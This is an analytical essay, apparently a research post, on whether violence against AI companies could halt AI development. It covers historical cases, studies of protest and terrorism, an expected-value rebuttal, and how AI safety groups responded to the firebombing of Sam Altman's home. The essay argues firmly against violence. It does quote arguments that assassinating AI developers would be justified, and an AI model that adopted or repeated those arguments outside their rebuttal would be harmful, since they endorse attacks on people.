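The abandoned nuclear power station at Lemóniz, on the coast of northern Spain near Bilbao, suggests that violence can sometimes work. Construction of its two reactors began in 1972. ETA, an armed group that wanted an independent Basque state, joined the fight against the plant in 1977. A bomb killed two workers, Andrés Guerra and Alberto Negro, in March 1978, according to the Auñamendi Encyclopedia's *Lemoniz Nuclear Power Plant*. ETA kidnapped and murdered the chief engineer, José María Ryan, in 1981 and murdered the project director, Ángel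 Pascual, in May 1982, and the plant never opened.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists* reported after the second murder that work on the almost finished plant had stopped for more than a year because employees had left their jobs under threat. Iberduero, the plant's owner, claimed to have lost over $400 million in 1981 alone. This is strong evidence that violence delayed work at one site.

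It is much harder to say that violence caused the cancellation, because the plant also faced enormous peaceful opposition. *Controversia nuclear en España* (Fernández, Cuevas and Vergara, 2021) describes a popular campaign that began in 1974 and grew into one of the world's main anti-nuclear movements. In February 1978 more than 1,000 people came to a church to hear campaigners debate the plant with nuclear engineers. According to the Auñamendi Encyclopedia, opponents had already stopped two other planned Basque plants, at Deba and Ea, in 1975 and 1976. A lawsuit could succeed even under Franco's dictatorship, as it did in 1973, when the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Peñíscola, a Mediterranean town that had sued to keep a nuclear plant away.

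Politicians did not simply give in to ETA either. In 1981, the group attacked Iberduero more than 200 times, yet the leading Basque party still leaned towards approving Lemóniz on certain conditions, according to the Auñamendi Encyclopedia. After Pascual's murder, the Spanish and Basque governments both said they were determined to continue.

In 1984 a new socialist government introduced a national moratorium that covered Lemóniz. It also ended work on two reactors at Valdecaballeros, in the south-west, far from the Basque Country, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Spain*. In *¿España nuclearizada?*, de la Torre and Rubio-Varas find that economic and financial problems influenced the government more than environmental or political ones. Electricity companies had planned for demand to keep rising and had borrowed so heavily that the state had to rescue them. The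 planned nuclear programme shrank from 22,000 megawatts to 7,500.

Historians and engineers still hold ETA partly responsible. Fernández and his co-authors think that ETA's intervention and Spain's transition to democracy both reinforced the decision to adopt the moratorium. The American Nuclear Society's *Spain's Nuclear History* attributes the end of Lemóniz to the deaths and the moratorium together. That seems fair, because the plant was nearly complete when the first engineer died. Without the murders it might have been running by 1984, and Spain kept the reactors that were already running. But nobody can tell whether it would have opened despite so much public opposition, or whether the delay would have ended the project if the companies had not been in financial trouble.

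Lemóniz therefore shows that violence can help to stop a dangerous technology at a particular place, but it gives much less support to the idea that violence could stop AI. ETA was an organised armed group that campaigned for years against a plant that couldn't be moved, in a region where part of the population supported the group. Even so, it didn't end nuclear power in Spain, where companies completed two other reactors after the moratorium began, and France kept building reactors across the border.

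Closing Lemóniz removed the danger of an accident there for families in Bilbao, and reactors hundreds of miles away threatened them much less. Distance would not protect them from a superintelligence, so every country able to build one would need to stop to give them the same protection. Even within Spain, it took a government decision to stop the nuclear plants that ETA had not attacked.

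## What violence does to a cause and to policy

Only governments could impose a lasting halt on AI development, so violence would have to work mainly by changing what voters and officials want. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that violence usually turns them against the cause. He says statistics show that movements with nonviolent doctrines reach their goals more often, especially in countries with functioning police, and that factions that abandon their morals lose the public's sympathy and then fail. A fair amount of research supports this view, but some contradicts it, and almost none concerns a campaign to restrict a technology.

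### Campaigns to overthrow governments

The best-known evidence comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or liberate a territory between 1900 and 2006, and found that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded. Chenoweth had suspected beforehand that only violent force achieved major political change, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019).

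Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mainly to who takes part. Nonviolent campaigns attract more people, win sympathy abroad and persuade some of the government's own supporters to change sides. Armed groups rely on a small number of active supporters and give the government an excuse to strike back. This explanation applies to AI better than the percentages do. A campaign against superintelligence needs engineers, officials and some executives to change sides, which they are unlikely to do if they are afraid of the movement.

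The comparison has a selection problem. People may take up arms mostly against governments so brutal that peaceful protest would fail too. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay said that almost all recent civil wars began as peaceful protests that governments dispersed with gunfire. If researchers count such a conflict as a violent campaign, they may blame violence for a defeat that began when peaceful protest failed.

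Peaceful campaigns have also become less successful, according to *Pillars of Protest*, a report from Norway's development agency, Norad. Chenoweth wrote in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, compared with 8% of violent ones.

Changing technology policy is also very different from removing a ruler. A revolution has to succeed only once, in one country, while a ban on superintelligence would need several governments to agree and then enforce it for years. An American movement can't organise mass protests in Beijing. Members of Stop AI liked to cite Chenoweth and Stephan's work in support of nonviolence. It does support that policy, but they can't use it to estimate how likely they are to succeed.

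### Terrorism

An attack by one person on an AI company has more in common with terrorism than with an uprising. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms examined 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations. He found that they had achieved three of their 42 policy goals, or 7%. Groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets consistently failed.

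Abrahms thinks this is because people infer what attackers want from the harm they do. If a group kills civilians, the public concludes that the group wants to destroy their society and sees no point in making concessions. Something similar has already happened with AI, since Lubrano's study grouped the attack on Sam Altman's home with the violence of extremists who want to eradicate all technology.

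The State Department's list is a poor sample because it includes groups that were still fighting and might yet have won, and leaves out earlier groups that won and went on to govern. Robert Pape reached a more worrying conclusion in 2003, finding that significant concessions followed six of 11 completed suicide terrorism campaigns. Some of these concessions were partial or temporary, and Pape's critics doubt that the attacks caused them.

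Page Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) makes a fairer comparison because it includes rebel groups that did not use terrorism as well as those that did. Among 104 groups that fought in civil wars between 1989 and 2004, those that used terrorism were less likely to win or to negotiate a settlement. But their wars lasted longer. This suggests that terrorism can help a group survive while making its goal harder to reach, which would be little use to someone who thinks humanity has only a few years left.

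Fortna counted only indiscriminate attacks on civilians, and all the groups she studied were rebel armies of some kind. Her results therefore apply less directly to one person who attacks a chosen company. But such a person has even less power than those rebels to force a government to negotiate.

### Protest and American voters

Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, a case closer to that of AI because the protesters wanted new laws in a democracy. He argued that the protests' effect depended largely on how newspapers and television covered them. Journalists wrote about civil rights when police or vigilantes attacked peaceful marchers, but about crime and disorder when the protesters were violent.

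Public concern changed in a similar way. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. By August 1967, after several summers of riots, about 41% named problems of social control such as crime and unrest.

The protests also seem to have shifted votes. In PoliSciData's summary of the results, peaceful protests were associated with a rise of 1.6–2.5% in the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties. In 1968, violent protests probably moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans and may have given Richard Nixon the presidency, the opposite of what most of the rioters wanted.

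Riots do not happen at random, so counties that had them might have voted differently anyway. Wasow compared counties with similar populations, but he told Science News, in *What the 1960s civil rights protests can teach us about fighting racism*, that only "godlike powers" would allow a true experiment. For violent protests, he used the weather as a partial substitute. Rain keeps people off the streets, so if places that happened to be dry had more riots and also moved towards the Republicans, the riots probably caused at least some of the movement. One estimate from this method is that Democrats lost 5.6 percentage points among white voters, with a margin of error from about one point to ten.

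Other studies of American cases reached different results. Wasow cites a study by Ryan Enos and colleagues that found the 1992 Los Angeles riot moved local voters in a liberal direction on education measures. He also cites the sociologist William Gamson, who found that American protest groups that used violence before 1945 succeeded more often than peaceful ones. Gamson suspected that violence worked only where the public already tolerated what the groups did. Enos warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying Wasow's results to the present, because racial politics have changed and the destruction in the 1960s was far greater.

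That warning applies even more strongly to AI. One man's failed firebombing is a much smaller event than a week of riots in dozens of cities, so it would probably change far fewer votes in either direction.

### A cautious review

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had reviewed the research on protest a few months earlier. The commenter gave a 90% probability that peaceful protests work, an 80% probability that violent protests don't, and only a 40% probability that violent protests backfire. The commenter is probably Michael Dickens, who gave the same 90% estimate for peaceful protests in an earlier review, *Do protests work?* (Dickens, 2025).

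Dickens's earlier review considered only natural experiments, in which something like the weather determines where protests take place. For example, the conservative Tea Party protests of 2009 seem to have raised the Republican vote share in the 2010 midterm elections by about 1.6 percentage points in counties where it stayed dry. He rejected a similar study of the Black Lives Matter protests because its method also found effects in periods before the main protests. He combined the results he trusted and found an average gain of about 1.6 points. The gain fell to 0.8 points when he added hypothetical studies with no effect, to allow for research that went unpublished because it found nothing.

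Dickens disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US, which organises protests, and would prefer to find that protests work. He noted that all the protests studied were large, American and close enough to mainstream opinion to attract crowds across the country. Wasow's study was the only natural experiment he had on how violence affects voting. He said he didn't examine it closely because he would advise against violence whatever it had found.

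Given so little evidence, it makes sense to be more confident that violence fails than that it backfires, since violence that changed nothing would fail without backfiring. Yudkowsky's claim that violent factions lose public sympathy "and then they fail" is closer to the claim that violence backfires, which the commenter thought less likely than not. Yudkowsky's main argument depends only on the safer claim that violence would not work.

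### What experiments have found

Other researchers show people news stories about protests and ask what they think of the protesters or their cause. Orazani and colleagues combined 16 such studies, 14 of them experiments, in a 2021 meta-analysis called *Social movement strategy*. Stories about nonviolent protest raised support by 0.25 standard deviations, a small but clear effect. The estimated effect of stories about violent protest was −0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12, which is consistent with modest harm, no effect or a slight benefit. The results suggest that a violent protest loses the support a peaceful one would have gained, but not that violence reliably turns people against a cause.

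Some experiments have found a clearer backlash. In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg gave 800 Americans an account of a clash between white nationalists and anti-racist protesters. When the anti-racists were violent, readers found them less reasonable and supported them less, while support for the white nationalists rose. If violence can increase support even for white nationalists, it could presumably do the same for AI companies.

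*Activist's Dilemma*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes six further experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff. Across several movements, including animal rights and opposition to abortion, extreme protests made people identify less with the protesters. The dilemma is that such acts are also good at getting the attention of people in power.

Duckman, Manekin and colleagues (2025), in *Race, Violence, and the Effectiveness of Protest*, report the result hardest to reconcile with the claim that violence never works. They described protests about policy to American citizens, members of civic organisations and public officials. People disapproved of the violent protests but became more responsive to the protesters' demands. Among the peaceful protests, only those by black protesters made people more responsive.

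This weakens the common argument that violence must fail because it is unpopular. But the participants were reacting to imaginary protests, and officials facing a real attack also have to consider whether a concession would encourage more violence. No official can grant a worldwide ban on superintelligence the way a city can change a policing rule after a riot, because the ban depends on other governments. The easiest way for officials to respond to an attack on an AI company is to protect the company.

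A similar limit applies to the argument in *Violence, What is It Good for?* (Onursal, Hobbs and Wright, 2023) that waves of riots can make protesters more likely to succeed. In this account, protesters learn from each confrontation, and the government gradually runs out of resources and the will to resist. That requires a large movement willing to riot repeatedly. The people who fear extinction from AI don't have such a movement, and hardly any of them want one.

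### When radicals help moderates

Even if violence makes an attacker unpopular, it might help peaceful campaigners by making them look reasonable. Sociologists call a movement's extreme wing its radical flank, and they call that wing's effect on support for moderates the radical flank effect. The effect can raise or lower that support.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 participants in which a radical group increased support for a moderate one. In the second experiment, everyone read about the same moderate climate group and another climate group that either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Average support for the moderates was about 69 out of 100 when the other group was peaceful and 73 when it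 was destructive. People were also more willing to sign the moderates' petitions or attend their events when the other group was destructive.

An experiment on animal rights gave a similar result. In both experiments, the moderates seemed less radical beside the radical group, and readers identified with them more. Extreme tactics had this effect, but extreme demands did not. The radicals lost support, while support for the wider cause did not change.

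Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found a weaker version of this in *The Radical Flank*. Radicals raised support for moderates in a British experiment about sustainable university catering, but in an American experiment about fracking they reduced only their own support. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock studied real campaigns against governments and found that armed groups fighting alongside a peaceful movement had no consistent effect on whether it succeeded.

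These experiments are good evidence that a radical flank need not ruin a movement, but much weaker evidence that an attack on an AI developer would help one. The gain from vandalism and stone-throwing was about four points out of 100, and nobody tested attempted murder. Simpson and colleagues admit that their design made a benefit more likely, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily compare them. They also warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents persuaded the public that the groups were really one. Opponents of AI regulation began making that argument within days of the firebombing. The accused had posted on a public forum run by PauseAI, which made it easier to connect him with peaceful campaigners, although the group says he was never a formal member.

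Even if attacking someone had a helpful flank effect, that would be as poor a reason to do it as signaling conviction, because the attacker would be hurting one person so that others might look better by comparison.

### Reasons to distrust the research

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay thought he was too sure of the statistics. One argued that violent revolutionaries who win rewrite the history to hide their violence, or else justify it. Governments also have a reason to tell discontented people that bombs don't work. If so, researchers may wrongly record some violent successes as peaceful.

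The commenter's example was the Weather Underground, an American group that carried out bombings in the 1970s and some of whose members later held university posts. Another reader correctly replied that a bomber's good career is not a victory for the cause. The group wanted a revolution and didn't get one. The commenter's general point still holds, though, and the American civil rights movement is a better example. It had armed supporters who guarded its activists, and popular accounts often leave them out.

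A second complaint was that experiments can't measure intimidation. A violent group may scare its critics into silence or into blaming somebody else, but a volunteer who reads a news story at home feels none of that fear. The number of abortion providers fell after attacks, which shows that fear can change behaviour. However, silencing a whole society takes repeated violence, and if a movement managed that, most of its members would want to stop what it had become.

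The commenter also suspected publication bias, claiming that nobody wants to write a paper showing that violent protest works and no reviewer wants to approve one. That is too strong, because Gamson, Pape, Onursal and Duckman all published roughly such findings. A weaker version is plausible, since the average effect in Orazani's meta-analysis was 0.39 standard deviations in published studies and 0.22 in unpublished ones. But that difference disappeared after adjustment for the kind of protest, and Dickens found no sign of bias in two further tests on the same studies.

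Essays meant to discourage violence are more obviously one-sided. A reader of *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* pointed out that supporters of terrorism were unlikely to correct its mistakes. Its author replied that two AI systems had checked it for errors, and that one had suggested adding the strongest case for violence. The author had refused, for fear that people would quote that case out of context. The refusal is understandable, but it leaves the essay's predictions largely untested.

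### How violence could harm efforts to control AI

*Rejecting Violence* predicts that a single violent act would probably leave everyone who worries about AI permanently branded as an extremist. Journalists would write about the crime instead of the danger, and people who found the arguments inconvenient would have an excuse to ignore them. There is some support for this in the environmental movement, where a few activists who committed arson or drove spikes into trees to stop loggers were enough to make "ecoterrorist" a familiar word. But a commenter on the essay replied that the most radical environmentalists are clearly separate from mainstream climate campaigners and have done them little harm. Both views may be right, since a movement can acquire an ugly label and still keep most of its influence.

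Yudkowsky thinks it makes sense for society to penalise a movement that appears to benefit from violence, even if its leaders condemn the violence. Otherwise, leaders could send assassins and disown them. But the penalty gives a movement's enemies a reason to provoke violence. He describes police who let looters join a march and then stop the marchers from restraining the looters. *Rejecting Violence* adds that opponents could stage an attack and blame it on people who fear AI, who would struggle to prove their innocence.

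According to the essay, violence would also lead to repression, including surveillance and seizures of assets. Banks, web hosts and the owners of meeting halls might refuse to deal with campaign groups. Some of this has happened before. American authorities have infiltrated environmental groups, and several studies that Wasow cites found that police spending rose after the riots of the 1960s. Peaceful campaigners would suffer much of the harm because they have public offices, bank accounts and membership lists, which a lone attacker may lack.

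The essay predicts that violence would also lead AI companies to cite security as a reason to cancel outside audits, classify their research and weaken protections for whistleblowers, and that governments would move decisions about AI into closed meetings. Campaigners depend on tests, leaks and public hearings for much of their evidence that AI is dangerous. Losing that evidence would make it harder for them to persuade anyone, and harder for governments to check that companies were obeying a treaty.

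Violence could also reduce the influence of the people best placed to change a company's course. Officials might cancel meetings with safety groups, and executives might avoid anyone who shared the attacker's fears. Many people with those fears work at the companies, and an engineer who said the next model might kill everyone could start to look like a security risk. Cautious researchers might then quit, leaving the work to less cautious ones.

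Almost everything on the essay's list is plausible, but, as with its prediction about China, it presents no evidence for any of it.

### What has happened since April 2026

The predictions that AI critics would be blamed soon came true. Within a week of the firebombing, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, called some criticism of AI "not necessarily responsible" and said that it had consequences. Duffy reported that Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all AI critics together, though he later took a kinder view of Lehane's remarks. Wolfe's objection is slight evidence against the prediction that staff would unite behind the company.

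Security has become a bigger concern, but it is hard to say how much one attack contributed. Ellis and colleagues reported in July that violent threats against AI companies were rising and turning into real incidents. Long before April, OpenAI was encouraging staff to take off their badges before leaving the office. Several groups that research terrorism have also published work on opposition to AI, including the CSIS study in October. This research falls well short of the surveillance and seizures that *Rejecting Violence* predicts, but it could still influence how the police see campaigners.

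The larger predictions have not held up well so far. Outside scrutiny of AI companies increased in some ways, since Anthropic let METR in, though with redactions, and the White House accord calls for outside auditors. Representative Ansari was still willing to call for a ban on superintelligence, and the United States and China began their talks. The head of Anthropic called for a slowdown five months later, which would be unlikely if the movement had been permanently branded as extremist.

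This record shows only that the harm from one failed attack was limited. A death, or a series of attacks, could have much worse effects. The movement may also have lost some support because of the firebombing and then regained it for other reasons, mainly the July break-in at Hugging Face, which made the danger from AI look more real.

Accounts of the later talks, accord and pauses attribute them to causes other than the attack, though someone looking at the same events might conclude that it helped. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, told Duffy that radical outbursts have sometimes made moderates more credible, and that the movement was "gaining visibility and leverage" even as people criticised its fringe. He said this within days of the attack, before anyone could have measured its effect.

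Opinion polls could separate these explanations only if the same pollster had asked the same question just before 10 April and again soon afterwards. A comparison between March and October, for example, would mostly reflect the summer's news about AI systems breaking into other companies' computers. Polls from before the attack show how much support the movement could lose. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. A cause that most people already favour has less need to shock them into paying attention and more reason to avoid frightening them.

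### Why higher stakes do not settle the matter

Some people accept that violence would probably backfire but think that the stakes are high enough to justify the gamble. A simple calculation shows what is wrong with this. Suppose an attack has a probability *q* of lowering the risk of extinction by an amount *a*, and a probability 1 − *q* of raising it by an amount *b*. Its expected effect, counting a reduction in risk as positive, is:

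*qa* − (1 − *q*)*b*

Suppose the attack has a 20% chance of lowering the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points and an 80% chance of raising it by 0.05 points. The expected reduction is 0.02 points and the expected increase is 0.04, so on average the attack raises the risk by 0.02 points. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 1.6 million lives.

If the attacker also counts 100 trillion people who might live in the future, the possible benefit and the possible harm grow by the same factor, and the expected loss rises from 1.6 million lives to about 20 billion. Raising the stakes this way cannot turn an attack with an expected loss into one with an expected gain.

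Whether the attack raises or lowers the risk on average depends on *q* and on the ratio of *a* to *b*. In this example, it lowers the risk only if its chance of helping is more than one-third. If *q* were 40% instead of 20%, the attack would lower the risk by only 0.01 points on average. Nobody knows *q* well enough to tell these cases apart, and an attacker is likely to overestimate it, for the same reason that the highest bidder at an auction tends to overpay.

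The formula leaves out the possibility that an attack changes nothing, as many would. Including it brings the result closer to zero without changing its sign. As a rough illustration, the commenter's 80% chance that violence doesn't work and 40% chance that it backfires leave a 20% chance that it helps and a 40% chance that it does nothing. For the result to be positive, violence would have to do more than twice as much good when it helped as harm when it backfired. These percentages express confidence in general claims about protest, so they can't be used as the odds for any particular attack.

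A better objection, from a committed pessimist, is that if the risk of extinction is already 98%, an attack can raise it by at most two percentage points but could in principle lower it by far more. Pessimism about the risk, unlike a larger population, can therefore change the balance between *a* and *b*. But the pessimist would need a reason to expect a large reduction, and the evidence on replaceability suggests that private attacks would barely slow AI development. The remaining 2% is also humanity's entire chance of survival, including through a treaty or a breakthrough in alignment. A rise in risk from 98% to 99% would halve that chance, and *Rejecting Violence* notes that it would be catastrophic in expected value.

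The sum measures only the risk of extinction. It leaves out the harm to the person attacked and anyone else who gets hurt, and it doesn't account for whether they are liable to force or who has the authority to use it. Adding the victim to the sum would not fix this, because one life makes almost no difference to a total of eight billion, let alone 100 trillion. A victim's rights can protect him only if they limit what such a calculation may justify, so even a positive result would not show that the attack was permissible.

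## How AI safety groups have answered

PauseAI and Stop AI, the two best-known groups that protest against AI development, had both ruled out violence before anyone attacked Sam Altman's home. They disagree about whether protesters may break the law peacefully.

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023 to campaign for a halt to the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI rejects all illegal action. Everyone who joins its demonstrations agrees to its *Protesters Code of Conduct*, under which they must obey the law, avoid physical and verbal aggression, and report threatening behaviour to the organisers or the police. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, applied the same rule to two early activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quotes her as saying that she "kicked them out" after they pushed for civil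 disobedience.

The two men founded Stop AI in 2024. Its members blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices several times and let the police arrest them, and Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Before one sit-in, an organiser wrote that the group refused to work with any activist who had other plans. The protesters intended to plead necessity, a defence for people who commit a crime in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. In November 2025, during their trial, a member of their legal team served Altman with a subpoena onstage at a theatre. The group hoped the jury would ask him about the risk of extinction.

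The necessity defence resembles premise 4 of the argument for violence, since it excuses a normally forbidden act that prevents something worse. But Stop AI's protesters acted in public, used no force against anyone, and left a jury to decide whether the emergency was real, whereas someone who firebombs a house makes that decision alone.

### Stop AI and its co-founder

Stop AI, which is committed to nonviolence, expelled Kirchner in November 2025. Its statement at the time, which Nirit Weiss-Blatt reproduced in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, alleged that he had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money. The group also said that he had renounced nonviolence and that the victim feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. It kept the money from him and told the police.

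Stop AI members met Kirchner later on the day of the alleged assault. He accepted responsibility, and they did not think he was an immediate threat. On the morning of 21 November they found his home unlocked and empty, so they alerted the security teams of the main AI companies and published a warning for anyone else who might be at risk. David Krueger called the companies separately. Stop AI also appealed to Kirchner directly, telling him that as far as it knew he had not yet done anything he couldn't come back from. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, according to Goldman.

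Stop AI reported its own co-founder to the police, even though this gave its critics their best example. That is better evidence of sincerity than any statement of principle. The case also shows how hard prediction is, since people who had worked with Kirchner for more than a year and had just seen him lose control still misjudged how worried they should be.

A critic could argue that breaking the law peacefully makes it easier to break it violently, which would favour PauseAI's ban on all lawbreaking. Kirchner's case fits that theory, but it is only one case, and the man accused of the firebombing had spent two years on PauseAI's server.

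### The suspect's connection to the groups

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that Daniel Moreno-Gama, whom some critics described as a "PauseAI activist", held no role in the group, took part in no campaigns and attended no events. It says he had joined the group's public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators gave him a warning for one they found ambiguous.

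The two sides disagree more about what to call him than about the facts. He posted 34 messages in two years, or about one every three weeks, which is more than a passer-by would post but very little for an activist. Critics also point to a December 2025 message in which he wrote that it was time to act, though that could mean an attack or a letter to Congress. Elmore told Goldman that the server belonged to the global group, not hers, and that the poster had not taken on any official role.

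His presence on the server also does not show where his beliefs came from. PauseAI's rhetoric may have influenced him, or he may have sought out the server because he was already afraid, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*.

After the attack, PauseAI banned the suspect, and a moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban. Colleagues stopped the deletion once they realised investigators might need the messages. Discord then banned him from the whole platform, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

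He had also joined Stop AI's online forum several months before the attack. The group says he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Moderators answered with a firm "yes", and he never posted there again.

The moderators had little reason to do more. A newcomer might ask that question to find out whether the group tolerates violent people, and unlike in Kirchner's case, the moderators had no assault or threat to report. If they called the police about every uncomfortable question, the police would soon stop taking their reports seriously.

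A group can still prepare for ambiguous cases. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* bans threats and lists responses ranging from an informal reminder to a permanent ban and a referral to the authorities. Under PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol*, volunteers report signs of distress or sudden changes in behaviour to a named person, who can suggest a crisis line or contact the police. The protocol is mainly meant to protect participants, especially children, from harassment and abuse. It would probably help with someone visibly desperate, but it gives moderators no specific guidance on someone who seems to be talking himself into violence.

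Agustín Covarrubias helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI. He thought it wrong to blame AI safety advocates for the attacks, but said people could mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme action. He concluded preventing radicalisation had to be "an active, ongoing effort", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*.

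### The condemnations of April 2026

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, responded on the day of the firebombing. In *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" and asked the police to hold whoever was responsible to account. PauseAI condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment, and wished Altman and his family safety. Stop AI said its current leaders were committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements".

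MIRI's leaders responded in their own names. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, Nate Soares argued that when people kill for a cause, political leaders who then support it feel like cowards giving in to terrorists. Eliezer Yudkowsky published his long essay against violence. Krueger denounced the attack and predicted it would backfire.

The same newsletter relayed a complaint that such condemnations rest mainly on costs and benefits, so that the objection to violence is strategic rather than moral. This is true of some of the posts, though it describes PauseAI's position less well. PauseAI warns in its code for protesters that violence undermines the message, but in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* it also says that attacks like those on Altman are against its objectives and, "more to the point, they are morally wrong".

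### Does talk of extinction produce violence?

Two days after the firebombing, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" needed to look seriously at what they had "helped incite". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said that the rhetoric of people who want to pause or stop AI was "out of control" and had always had the potential to cause violence, according to The Straits Times.

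Weiss-Blatt has developed this criticism furthest. She argues that young, anxious people looking for a purpose can conclude from talk of doom that extreme action is necessary, even if nobody suggests it to them. She thinks the people who spread the fear share responsibility for what follows. She does not claim that the main campaigners want violence, and says Elmore never advocates it but keeps "raising the stakes about doom". Émile Torres gave a similar warning before Kirchner disappeared. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Torres said in 2025 that people worried about AI might start talking about targeted killings, and mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing.

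Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, gave a plausible explanation for this in Tech Policy Press. She wrote that people who expect an apocalypse may tolerate more risk and so become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. Her examples include the Islamic State and the Zizians, a cult-like group that has been linked to six deaths and whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. But none of those killed was an AI developer, so the case is poor evidence that fear of AI leads people to attack those who build it.

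Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is roughly 100 million adults, and almost none of them attack anyone, so belief in an approaching apocalypse is a poor predictor of whether a particular person will become violent. The belief could still matter across a whole population. If one believer in ten million became violent because of what he had read, he might kill someone, and nobody could have identified him beforehand.

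There are rival explanations for the violence. Robert Pape, a political scientist who studied suicide terrorism, has found that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence against officials or corporations in support of their beliefs. Mowshowitz points out that threats have risen against both Republicans and Democrats, which AI cannot explain. He was most frightened by the reaction of ordinary Instagram users, who cheered the attack on Altman for reasons unrelated to extinction. Mauro Lubrano told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups critical of AI. He thinks dismissing their concerns is more dangerous, and cites the Luddites, English textile workers who opposed the unrestrained introduction of machinery and turned to violence after nobody listened to them. But he also told AFP that attackers are not really lone wolves, because they belong to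 a "digital ecosystem", which partly supports Weiss-Blatt's view.

A common reply to the critics is that AI executives talk about extinction too. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* cites Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". After the attack, he asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric". The reply fairly answers anyone who blames only the campaigners, but it doesn't show that talk of extinction is harmless, since both groups could be contributing to the danger. Abrams holds the industry's leaders partly responsible and wants them to speak about risk in a sober, factual way. That is good advice about tone, but a sober tone can't do much to make the message reassuring when the speaker honestly puts the chance of extinction at 50%.

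### Why stating a danger is not incitement

American law counts speech as incitement only if the speaker intends it to cause imminent lawless action and it is likely to do so. A prediction that superintelligence would kill everyone does not meet that test. Critics therefore often use a looser term, "stochastic terrorism", for speech that makes it more likely that some stranger will turn violent.

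Mowshowitz quotes a post that calls this idea unfalsifiable and notes that Democrats and Republicans have both used it to blame each other for the acts of strangers. Somebody replied with the words attributed to Henry II before his knights murdered Thomas Becket, "who will rid me of this troublesome priest". The original poster answered that this was simply incitement. The exchange shows that a speaker can ask for violence without mentioning it, so speakers should be judged by whether they are asking for it. Yudkowsky, Soares and PauseAI have all asked people not to be violent.

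In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that no movement can restrain every follower, since some people in any population are mentally ill. He also thinks silence would do too much harm, and that people need to be able to criticise companies that build dangerous AI models. His example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find serious security flaws in every major operating system and browser. He says it could have taken down the American power grid if it had escaped control or somebody had misused it.

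Krueger calls the criticism a double standard. After the shootings of Democratic legislators in Minnesota and the killing of the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk, most people blamed a deranged individual, not a whole political movement. He suspects that movements usually turn violent because of violent repression rather than their ideas, though he admits that attacks on abortion clinics are an exception. That exception matters here because the attackers were trying to prevent what they saw as mass murder.

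Krueger also wrote that the danger from AI was "simply a fact, not a radical or violent ideology". A reader answered that people with dangerous ideologies also regard their core beliefs as facts. The reader did not think people who want to pause AI held a dangerous ideology, but thought Krueger was defending them badly. This criticism seems right. Campaigners should defend themselves by pointing to their conduct as well as to the evidence for their beliefs.

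### Describing consequences and calling people murderers

Mowshowitz defends the right to describe the danger but thinks some campaigners should change how they talk about people. He says that if they believe anyone who builds superintelligence will kill everyone, they should say so, because that is a claim about "cause and effect". He also accepts stating a probability of extinction or calling superintelligence an existential threat. But he thinks campaigners should not call its developers murderers or evil, even if they think the description is accurate. He also wants them to stop saying that AI companies brought violence on themselves, or that violence is the inevitable result of failing to stop them.

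One objection is that this changes very little, because a frightened listener who believes a man's work will kill everyone can work out for himself that the man is a threat. One post that Mowshowitz collected made this argument, claiming that assassination would clearly be justified if Altman were going to cause extinction.

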